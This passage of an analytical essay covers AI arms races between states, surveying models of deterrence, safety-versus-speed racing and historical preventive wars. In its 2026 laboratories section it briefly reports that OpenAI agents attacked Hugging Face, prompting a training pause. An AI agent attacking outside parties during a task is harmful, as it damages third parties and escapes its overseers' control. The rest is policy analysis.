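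He cites Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airfields, for which agents smuggled drones deep into Russia, as evidence that smuggling can work. But the drones' targets included long-range bombers of the kind that carry Russia's nuclear weapons. The attack also supports Aschenbrenner's idea that cheap drones could destroy part of a deterrent on the ground, at least when the aircraft are parked in the open.

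### Why more data may not find the missiles

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a more technical argument about sensor fusion in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Sensor fusion combines data from satellites, drones, microphones and intercepted signals into a single picture. Herbert Lin of Stanford explains the argument in his review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025).

Part of the difficulty is that data can be wrong. An intercepted order may be fake, and a sensor may be faulty. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of which sources to trust, but cannot derive that theory from the data, because those data might be wrong too.

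The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation. Many arrangements of enemy forces may be consistent with the same observations. Further observations rule some of them out but must be reconciled with all the earlier ones, and this work can grow faster than any plausible supply of computers. If a satellite sees 20 identical trucks at noon and 20 at one o'clock, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the trucks in the two pictures. A computer can find the best match for two pictures quickly, but for three or more nobody knows a method that is quick in every case, and an answer that arrives after the trucks have moved is useless for a strike.

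Fearon's reading of Geist's book, that no computer could solve the sensor problem well enough for a disarming strike, is too strong. Lin, who admires the book, points out that the mathematical result applies to the worst possible case, and that real battlefields may usually be easier. Lin also notes that computers can often find a nearly optimal answer with much less work.

Both qualifications help an attacker less than they might seem to. The defender can try to create the worst case by mixing real launchers with decoys, and a nearly complete list of submarines is not good enough if the missing one can destroy several cities. A more serious weakness is that Geist's result, which limits what computers can do with ambiguous data, doesn't show that the data will stay ambiguous. If a sensor could recognise a real launcher beyond doubt, or a drone could follow a submarine from the moment it left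 port, the attacker would need little further computation.

The record so far supports Geist. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that in the first quarter of the next century it would be possible to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". That period has passed, and mobile missiles are still hard to find. Lin notes that when radar exposed bombers, air forces flew lower, jammed the radar and scattered strips of foil to confuse it. When missile defences appeared, the superpowers put several warheads and decoys on each missile. A defender can use AI to design such tricks and can test them against its own forces, which it knows much better than the attacker does. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) had already concluded in *Military Deception* that technologies for misleading an enemy were outdoing those that promised a complete view of the battlefield.

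### What these limits do not cover

The argument that the deterrent would survive depends heavily on the defender having time to respond. Decoys and new patrol routes might take months, but a new class of submarine takes decades. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI has sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had first deployed. They offer this as an illustration and say there are still very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

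The attacker would face delays as well. Fearon stresses that even a brilliant design must pass through factories, training and thousands of small decisions before it becomes a usable weapon. The United States could hardly use its 2026 lead, six to eight months at the present pace, to design, build and deploy a worldwide network of submarine detectors before China noticed and responded. If the same lead came to equal several years of progress at today's pace, and robots did the building, Fearon's confidence would have much less support. His main example, North Korea, shows that a deterrent can withstand a huge gap in wealth and weapons, but no nuclear state has yet faced a rival whose means of finding and destroying its weapons improved that quickly.

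His argument also doesn't cover some capabilities. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the people who control its nuclear weapons, though he considers such near-universal mind control fanciful. He doesn't know whether one side could find and remove every enemy intrusion in its own networks while disabling the enemy's networks. A side that could do this would gain a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a while.

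Subnuclear dominance is the most plausible of the remaining routes, because it does not require the leader to defeat the deterrent. A threat to destroy cities is credible when a state is defending its existence, but much less so when it is defending an uninhabited island, a trade route or a share of the world's markets. The leader could take many such things one at a time without giving the laggard a good enough reason to start a nuclear war. Fearon accepts that better weapons might let a state seize marginal territory, and that AI-improved targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, since attackers have to cross open ground.

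A laggard with a working deterrent would still lose wealth and influence under subnuclear dominance, but it would not be at the leader's mercy. In the last section's worked example, its chances would fall from 0.5 to something closer to 0.45 than to 0.1. A small fall gives it little reason to attack unless the fall is very sudden. The strongest motive for a late attack therefore still depends on the possibility that the deterrent will fail.

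### Would a small chance of failure be enough?

A laggard could attack even if it believed that its deterrent would probably survive the leader's AI. The worked example gives a rough idea of how likely failure would have to seem. Suppose again that the laggard has an even chance of winning a war fought now and that war costs 0.2 of the prize. If its deterrent survives, its chance stays at 0.5. If the deterrent fails, its chance falls to 0.1. When offered the whole prize for this year, the laggard attacks only if it thinks the deterrent is more than about 26% likely to fail, or 44% if war would cost 0.3. A 5% probability of failure would not be enough in either case.

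In a crisis, smaller doubts could be dangerous. Suppose a government scores peace at 0, being struck first at −100, and striking first at −80 because it would still suffer terrible retaliation. It should strike first only if it is more than 80% sure that the enemy is about to do so. If AI makes its first strike effective enough to raise the score for striking first to −40, the threshold falls to 40%. The enemy can make the same calculation, so it will be more afraid and more likely to strike, which gives the first government more reason to fear an attack.

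Fearon expects the danger to come from this kind of mutual fear in an intense crisis or at the start of a war. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely because few leaders would think the possible gain worth the risk. RAND reached a more worrying conclusion after a series of workshops in 2017. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that the participants' work suggested even a modest improvement in one country's ability to locate missiles might lead its rival to consider building more nuclear weapons, or even striking first.

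Building more weapons is the easier choice, and the one governments have usually made. But an arms race to restore the deterrent is also risky. A government that fears losing its submarines may decide to fire as soon as radar indicates an attack, or may let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. Either policy makes a disarming strike harder and an accidental war more likely.

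### What leaders believe

Fearon's argument is about what AI could do, but Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, writes in another chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection that the danger of war depends more on what decision-makers think it could do. He lists four capabilities that enthusiasts have claimed for AGI: irresistible offensive weapons, defences that make their owner invulnerable even to a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for reprogramming a rival's politics. A government could attack because it feared one of these capabilities, even if that capability were impossible.

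A false belief of this kind would be hard to correct. Suppose China wrongly comes to believe that the United States can use AI to track its submarines. An American denial would prove little, because the United States would also deny it if it were true, to keep the ability secret. To prove that it could not track the submarines, it would have to reveal what its sensors can and cannot detect, which would help Chinese submarines hide. Meanwhile, American companies and strategists would go on saying in public that superintelligence will bring military dominance. Chinese planners, whose job is to prepare for the worst, could reasonably decide not to rely on an American denial when their country's survival is at stake.

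The leader could make the opposite mistake. Its AI might estimate a 95% chance of disarming the rival, and its generals would have no test data to check this against. Fearon warns that it would be very difficult to tell whether AI forecasts of such unprecedented events were better than human ones or highly misleading. A government that trusted the estimate might make demands it would otherwise have thought too dangerous, and the rival, trusting its own deterrent, might refuse them. Each could then enter a crisis expecting the other to back down.

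Experts might correct some of these errors, but few of them know both nuclear weapons and AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, noted that nuclear specialists do not necessarily keep up with the latest advances in AI. According to the 80,000 Hours summary of March 2026, they concluded that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. A cautious government might still worry about the chance that it will.

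Mueller adds that frightening beliefs lead to war only if deterrence also fails, meaning that leaders decide using force is worth the risks. The Chinese leadership might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and use it more effectively. It might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and assumes that economies and armed forces will need more than a few years after that to absorb it. A government that shared these expectations would have time to hide its weapons better and to find out whether its fears were justified.

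## What models of an AI race say about safety

A government that is losing the AI race can order its laboratories to go faster instead of attacking. The quickest way to do that may be to skip tests or deploy a system before anyone understands it. If the system then caused a catastrophe, the leading state would probably suffer too. Economists and political scientists have modeled this choice mathematically, and many of their models build on a short paper from 2013.

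### How rivals trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a number drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety level then affects the outcome. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone equally.

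A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 1. The leader has a capability of 0.8 and the laggard 0.5. If the leader took every precaution, its score would be −0.2, and the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.7. The laggard would do this, since losing is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.3, the level at which overtaking it is no longer worthwhile. The leader's score is then 0.5, which the laggard could match only by dropping all precautions and making disaster certain. So the leader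 wins, but the threat of being overtaken has led it to accept a 70% chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity in the example were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6. The laggard would then get half of 0.6, or 0.3, by conceding. It would also get 0.3 by winning, because it would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to win.

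When µ is 1, the average gap between two teams is one third. If enmity is also 1, the leader's average safety is therefore one third, and the chance of disaster is two thirds. With five teams, the average gap between the top two shrinks to one sixth, and the chance of disaster rises to five sixths.

Armstrong and colleagues repeat the calculation for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that do not know even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

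| Teams | Enmity | µ | No capabilities known | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. So does a higher µ, because when capabilities vary more widely, the one point a team gains by dropping every precaution matters less. Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind doesn't know whether cutting corners would help it. The paper concludes that information is dangerous in general, but the third row shows that when enmity is low, teams that know each other's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

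More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, although the paper finds an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry among more firms also shifts its resources towards speed.

In these models, a cautious leader can become dangerous because its rival is close and it fears that rival's victory. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or enmity for the United States and China.

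### What rivals should know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the team with the lower score some chance of winning. It uses "decisiveness" to mean how strongly a lead in performance affects the result. In its formula, a team that leads by half a point wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 6.

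More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether states should know each other's capabilities. Two states that learn they are far apart feel less pressure to cut safety, since the leader is likely to win anyway. If they learn they are close, both will cut safety. In the paper's main numerical example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches 6, and more dangerous above that.

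They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. American spending rose sharply, and the United States later tested a bomb even though some of its scientists still had some fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The history fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which alone would explain much of the hurry.

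It is hard to say how decisive an AI race would be. If more chips reliably bring more progress, even a small lead might decide the race. If superintelligence depends on an idea nobody has had yet, a state that is behind could find it first by luck. Publishing the gap between American and Chinese models might therefore calm the race or make it worse.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example because every serious test is risky. Both states then take less care, since neither can make the race safe by itself. AI is probably closer to this case, because the trailing state's system could escape control even if the leader's worked perfectly.

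### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race with many rounds. States learn more about a technology over time, and in each round they can wait or use what they have. A state can use the most powerful version it can build, or a weaker version that is safer because the state understands it better. A laggard at the lowest level of knowledge has only one version, which it barely understands.

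In a simplified example, the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys its system now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of losing anyway. Deploying is the better choice if losing is more than a quarter as bad as a disaster. If the chance of winning were only 5% and the chance of disaster stayed at 10%, losing would have to be more than two thirds as bad. A state may therefore take the risk when it is somewhat behind but give up when it is far behind. This fits an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

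The leader may hurry in response, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, both may become more careful, because the former laggard can now get the same performance from a version it understands better. So when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly good, a close race is safer than one with a clear leader. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a close race is always the most dangerous. The results differ partly because states in the later model can wait and learn.

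Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can make a race more dangerous. In one of their numerical cases, with fairly low enmity, neither state ever uses its most powerful version if each use carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, but both always use it if the risk is below about 17%. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make each use safer, but both states would start taking a risk they had been avoiding. Further improvements would then reduce the danger. When enmity is higher, states are more willing to use the dangerous version anyway, so safety research is more likely to help.

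The perverse effect is a weak reason to hold back safety research on AI, because it occurs only if developers know roughly how dangerous a system is and are withholding it for that reason. If they would release it anyway, making it safer is an improvement. But the model does give a reason to worry about tests and safeguards that make a government more confident than it should be.

In this model, a state takes risks with safety only if it is close enough to win by deploying early. At the present pace, a Chinese laboratory six to eight months behind might be that close. If an intelligence explosion turned the same lag into several years' worth of progress, the model predicts that the laggard would give up rather than take those risks. But the model leaves out the option of attacking, and a state with no hope of catching up might consider force. It might also accept a bargain. *The IAEA Solution*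 (Stafford and Trager 2022) models one in which the laggard gives up a technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

### When slowing down becomes an equilibrium

In a RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as a single choice made by each of two identical countries. Each can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by giving less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first and benefits more than the other, which still gains something from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, while a country that accelerates alone has a better than even chance. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or conflict.

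Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 40, and a country that accelerates alone comes first 70% of the time. Accelerating alone then raises its expected benefit from 70 at even odds to 82, before subtracting the loss both countries share. The kind of game they are playing depends on whether the gain of 12 is larger than that loss.

| Shared cost | Both at baseline | Accelerates alone | Stays at baseline alone | Both accelerate |
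|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 77 | 53 | 65 |
| 20 | 70 | 62 | 38 | 50 |

With a shared loss of 5, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both accelerate and each gets 65, although each would get 70 if both held back. With a loss of 20, neither gains by accelerating if the other holds back, so mutual caution becomes an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium because a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 50 by accelerating and 38 by holding back. A greater danger therefore turns the race into the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

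A country would not hold back while its rival accelerated, however large the shared harm. The study assumes that one country's acceleration causes all of the harm, so the second country adds none by following. That is a strong assumption, and Abraham and colleagues list it among those that later work might change. In the example, if the second country's acceleration added more than 12 to the harm, that country would do better to hold back even after its rival had accelerated.

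In another version, the countries choose a pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, earning some return from ordinary AI in each round. Suppose the shared cost is 5 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round. Mutual caution is stable if it earns each country at least 0.8 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance of arrival is 50%, it has to earn at least 7 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer when the shared cost is low. When the shared cost is 20, restraint becomes easier, because the expected damage from accelerating also gets closer. A government that believes AGI is near could become more or less cautious, depending on what it thinks AGI would do.

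If the countries can change pace in response to each other, each can also deter the other from speeding up by threatening to accelerate permanently in response. This can keep both cautious, provided AGI seems distant enough and both would do better with steady progress than in a race. The threat works only if each can detect the other's acceleration.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, drops the assumption that the states are equal. Each state can pause or race, and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. If both consider an uncontrolled superintelligence bad enough, both pause. When they are nearly equal, both can end up racing because each fears the other's victory. In another possible outcome, called "Subversion", the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because the leader's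 pause gives it a small chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more likely to pause, because experts and the public increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. But the evidence they cite includes open letters and opinion polls, which mostly reflect the views of people who would not decide whether to pause. The leaders of a state that is falling behind might share the public's fear and still think defeat would be worse.

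*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that states will rationally dismantle their safeguards if they see coming second in the race to AGI as an infinite loss. A company that is unsure about a new product can usually wait and learn from a rival's mistakes, but waiting doesn't protect a state in this way, because a rival's mistake with AGI could destroy both of them. The assumption of infinite loss is extreme. Such a loss outweighs any finite disaster by definition, so the result is a poor guide to how a government that fears both defeat and disaster would act.

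*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, adds sabotage. In its basic game, the US and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. In the other RAND study, repetition can support restraint. The general theory allows for both results, because repeated play makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

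Cooperation becomes possible in Root's game when he includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others. The two countries might then work together to prevent that spread. As in the other RAND study, a shared danger weakens the incentive to compete. But in both models this depends on both governments recognising the danger, and one government might not recognise it until very late.

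### What laboratories did in 2026

The conduct of AI companies offers some evidence about racing, though companies compete for profit rather than survival. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy resembles the leader's behaviour in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team takes only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

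A policy of pausing only with a significant lead resembles a strategy in a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race when that risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and "pacing" is. In pacing, the leader moves a certain distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up, while the follower always races. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium. Firms that are level can also pause together in the model, which the policy alone would not achieve.

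Laboratories nevertheless paused some training in 2026 while competing closely. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several rival companies soon expressed support, while critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established firms.

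The pauses are evidence against the view that a competitor will race whatever the danger. They are weaker evidence that a frightened state would show restraint, because they followed visible failures that threatened the companies' own reputations as well as the public. They were also short and covered only part of the companies' work. At the present pace, two weeks is less than a tenth of the American lead over China. In an intelligence explosion running ten times as fast, a two-week pause would let rivals who kept going make as much progress as laboratories now make in nearly five months.

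### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat secrecy as fixed. Fudenberg and Koh include a delay before outsiders can see what a firm has built, and find that a longer delay makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. But a state can choose what to hide. It might exaggerate its progress to discourage a rival, or conceal an accident that would have taught others caution. It might also steal the leader's methods and so catch up without cutting corners on safety. A government that suspects any of this cannot judge its rival's capability from appearances alone.

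The models also provide little information about how fast safety research advances. Fudenberg and Koh assume that it advances at a constant rate, whatever the firms do. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing would make technical safety research less likely to succeed. If so, a model with a fixed rate understates the harm of a race. A pause would also achieve little if nobody used the time for safety work.

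The models also leave out the leader's fear of sabotage. Suppose another three months of testing would cut the risk of disaster from 10% to 5%, and the leader thinks losing its project would be as bad as a disaster. If it sees a 20% chance that a rival will destroy the project during those months, it has a 76% chance of success if it waits and a 90% chance if it deploys at once. It would wait only if it put the chance of sabotage below about 5%. Fear of sabotage could also lead it to exclude outside inspectors or spread copies of the model across more sites, which might make a dangerous system harder to find and shut down. But a state that is behind would have less reason to rush its own programme if it were confident it could stop the leader by sabotage.

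## What past preventive wars and arms races show

Historians often attribute two of the largest wars of the twentieth century to a government's fear of falling behind. Since 1941, governments have also repeatedly had to decide whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme, the nearest historical equivalent to attacking an AI programme.

### Germany in 1914

Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August 1914, five weeks after a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. The German army planned to beat France in about six weeks, while Russia was assembling its forces, and then turn east. The plan could work only while Russia was slow to mobilise. But Russia was using French loans to build railways towards the German frontier. In the summer of 1914 it also adopted a programme to add nearly half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917.

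Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, wanted to fight before Russia finished arming. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, he called war unavoidable and added "the sooner the better", according to the diary of an admiral who was there. In the spring of 1914, he told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight a preventive war while it could still win. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the wartime chancellor, said in 1918 that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense". Jagow and Bethmann Hollweg gave these accounts after the war began, when German leaders had a strong motive to present it as self-defence.

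Fritz Fischer argued in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961) that the German government was chiefly pursuing dominance in Europe and beyond, which gives fear of Russia a smaller role in explaining the war. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility across several governments and describes German leaders who gambled that Russia would stay out. Jack Snyder's *Better Now Than Later* (2014) also complicates the preventive-war explanation by pointing out that leaders in nearly every continental power thought war would be better in 1914 than later, though they cannot all have been declining relative to each other. Something similar may be happening now, if Qian is right that Washington fears losing a race it leads.

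Moltke had wanted a war since at least 1912, but he got one only after an assassination in Sarajevo started a crisis. Fear of decline seems to have made German leaders accept an enormous risk during that crisis, but it had not been enough to make them attack without one. If this precedent holds, a state losing the AI race would be most dangerous during a dispute about something else, such as Taiwan.

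### Japan in 1941 and the oil embargo

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and President Roosevelt froze Japan's American assets. By early August the oil had stopped. Britain and the Dutch colonial government in the East Indies, now Indonesia, cut off their supplies too. The historian Jonathan Utley thinks Roosevelt meant to let some oil through, but that Dean Acheson and other officials blocked all of it by refusing to release the money Japan needed to pay for it. Other historians think Roosevelt cut off the oil deliberately.

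The Japanese navy estimated that it had enough oil for about two years, or 18 months if it had to fight. On 31 July its chief of staff, Osami Nagano, advised the emperor to fight soon, although he admitted he was not sure that Japan would win. Japan's position at sea was also expected to worsen. Its fleet was about 70% as large as the American fleet in late 1941, but Japanese planners expected that figure to fall to about 30% by 1944 because Congress had voted for a huge shipbuilding programme in 1940.

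In August 1941 a government institute in Tokyo had a group of young officials and officers act as a wartime cabinet, and they concluded that Japan would lose. The real cabinet heard the result and kept preparing for war. On 26 November the United States demanded that Japan withdraw from China as well as Indochina. On 7 December Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to stop it from interfering while Japan seized the oilfields of the East Indies.

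Scott Sagan argued in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988) that Japan's leaders were choosing between a war they might well lose and a decline they regarded as certain. Eri Hotta sees less calculation in the decision. Her *Japan 1941* (2013) describes ministers and admirals who privately doubted that Japan could win, but none of them wanted to be the one to call off the war. Michael Barnhart traces the conflict to the army's long effort to build a self-sufficient empire. He argues that Japanese expansion had already made war likely and that the embargo determined when it began.

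Under all three accounts, poor odds may not be enough to keep a frightened government at peace. In the worked example of preventive war, a state that is falling behind and has a small chance of success attacks only if war would cost it very little. Japan attacked despite a small chance of success and an enormous cost, either because its leaders thought the alternative was almost as bad as defeat or because nobody in the government was willing to add up the costs.

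American limits on chip sales to China resemble the oil embargo on Japan, because both withhold something the rival needs and cannot easily make. But the embargo created a more definite time pressure. The Japanese navy burned around 400 tons of oil an hour, so its leaders could work out the month their ships would run out of fuel. A Chinese data centre can run its existing chips for years, and Chinese companies can still buy domestic ones. Chip controls work more like the American shipbuilding programme, which left every Japanese ship afloat but made the fleet relatively weaker each year. The shipbuilding programme also contributed to Japan's decision to go to war, but it set no exact deadline, whereas an intelligence explosion might set one for China.

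Japan could also hope to seize the oil it needed, and it did get a good deal from the East Indies after capturing them. China could not count on getting chips this way from Taiwan. The island's chip factories rely on foreign machines, parts and software, and on engineers who might flee or refuse to work, so an invasion would probably stop production. A war over chips would make more sense as a way to deprive the United States of them than to obtain them.

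### Arms races and declining powers

In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but in only three of the other 71. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Wallace counted each pair of countries separately, so the two world wars supplied many of his cases. Paul Diehl retested the link in 1983 with a different measure of arming, and counted all the pairs in one conflict as a single case. In his data, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and about three-quarters of the wars had no such build-up before them.

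Susan Sample tried to resolve the disagreement in 1997 and found that military build-ups made disputes between great powers more likely to end in war before 1945, but not in the nuclear era. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) studied whole long-term rivalries rather than individual disputes, and found that rivals in an arms race were more likely to fight. It is hard to tell from these studies whether arming frightens the other side into war or states arm because they already expect one. The data also consist of military spending and troop numbers, so an AI race in which private companies buy most of the chips would hardly show up in them.

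The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the AI race with the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s. That race led to the Cuban missile crisis, and afterwards to treaties that limited nuclear tests and weapons. Ferguson wants Washington and Beijing to agree on treaties without first going through a similar crisis. The main Cold War rivals never fought each other directly during their very long arms race, but one case cannot show whether deterrence or luck prevented war.

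Studying only 1914 and 1941 selects for declines that ended in war. Around 1900, Britain gave way to the United States in several disputes in the Americas, and the two did not go to war. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons when it fell behind in the 1980s, but its leaders let their empire break up. In *Destined for War* (2017), Graham Allison counted 16 occasions in five centuries when a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and judged that 12 ended in war. Critics dispute his choice of cases, and 12 out of 16 is too high to apply to nuclear powers. The two rivalries on his list in which both sides had nuclear weapons or relied on nuclear allies did not end in war.

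### The American monopoly and the Soviet laggard, 1945–54

After August 1945 the United States had a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb, that no other country had. This put the Soviet Union in a position close to that of a state falling behind in AI, but it did not attack. According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Stalin ordered a crash programme, used secrets his spies had taken from the Manhattan Project, and refused to appear intimidated. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a copy of the American plutonium design. The programme was also reckless, and its first plutonium complex dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, where villagers downstream got their water.

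Some Americans wanted to use the American atomic monopoly before it ended. In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the capacity of any unfriendly country that began making atomic weapons to produce them. President Truman's government didn't do this, partly because it lacked the means. In mid-1947 the American stockpile held 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response to an attack. The government also thought it had time. In 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

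The debate intensified after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the White House disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended a general who had told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic facilities in a week. NSC-68, the main American strategy paper of that year, rejected preventive war on the grounds that the available bombs would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender and that most Americans would find such an attack repugnant. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989) shows that officials nevertheless took the idea seriously. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. His government formally ruled out preventive war the following year.

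Burdette and Demelash think the state with a monopoly is the more likely attacker. The best historical test of this view is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which ended without an attack. The test is weak, though, because Truman lacked the means of attack that a state with the only AGI would probably have.

### Threats to China in the 1960s

The United States considered attacking China's programme more concretely. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that President Kennedy feared a nuclear China would be unusually aggressive, and that his officials studied using tactical nuclear weapons and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or tolerate American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

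Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then argued that a Chinese bomb would change the military balance very little and that an attack would only postpone it and do serious political harm. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test than attack it without provocation. Whitlark, in *All Options on the Table*, attributes decisions like these to leaders' own beliefs about nuclear weapons. The change from Kennedy to Johnson fits her account, although President Johnson also faced an election that November and a growing war in Vietnam.

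By August 1964, American satellites had photographed a nearly finished nuclear test site at Lop Nur, but analysts thought China would not have enough plutonium for a bomb until after the end of the year. China exploded a bomb on 16 October using enriched uranium, which the Americans did not think it could yet produce in sufficient quantity.

By 1969 China had a small number of nuclear weapons and few ways to deliver them. In March, Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The United States let it be known that it would be seriously concerned. China's leaders agreed to negotiate over the border, but they were still frightened enough to leave Beijing in October. No attack came. Fuhrmann says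 the Soviet Union seriously contemplated a strike. Michael Gerson, who studied the crisis for the American research organisation CNA, thinks the threats were mainly a way of forcing China to negotiate. If he is right, the threats worked even though China had nuclear weapons.

Other governments also stopped at a late stage. Fuhrmann writes that Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation. In 1994 the American defence secretary, William Perry, was prepared to risk war to stop North Korea's nuclear programme, but diplomacy produced an agreement first. Pakistan and North Korea now both have nuclear weapons.

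### Osirak, the Syrian reactor and Stuxnet

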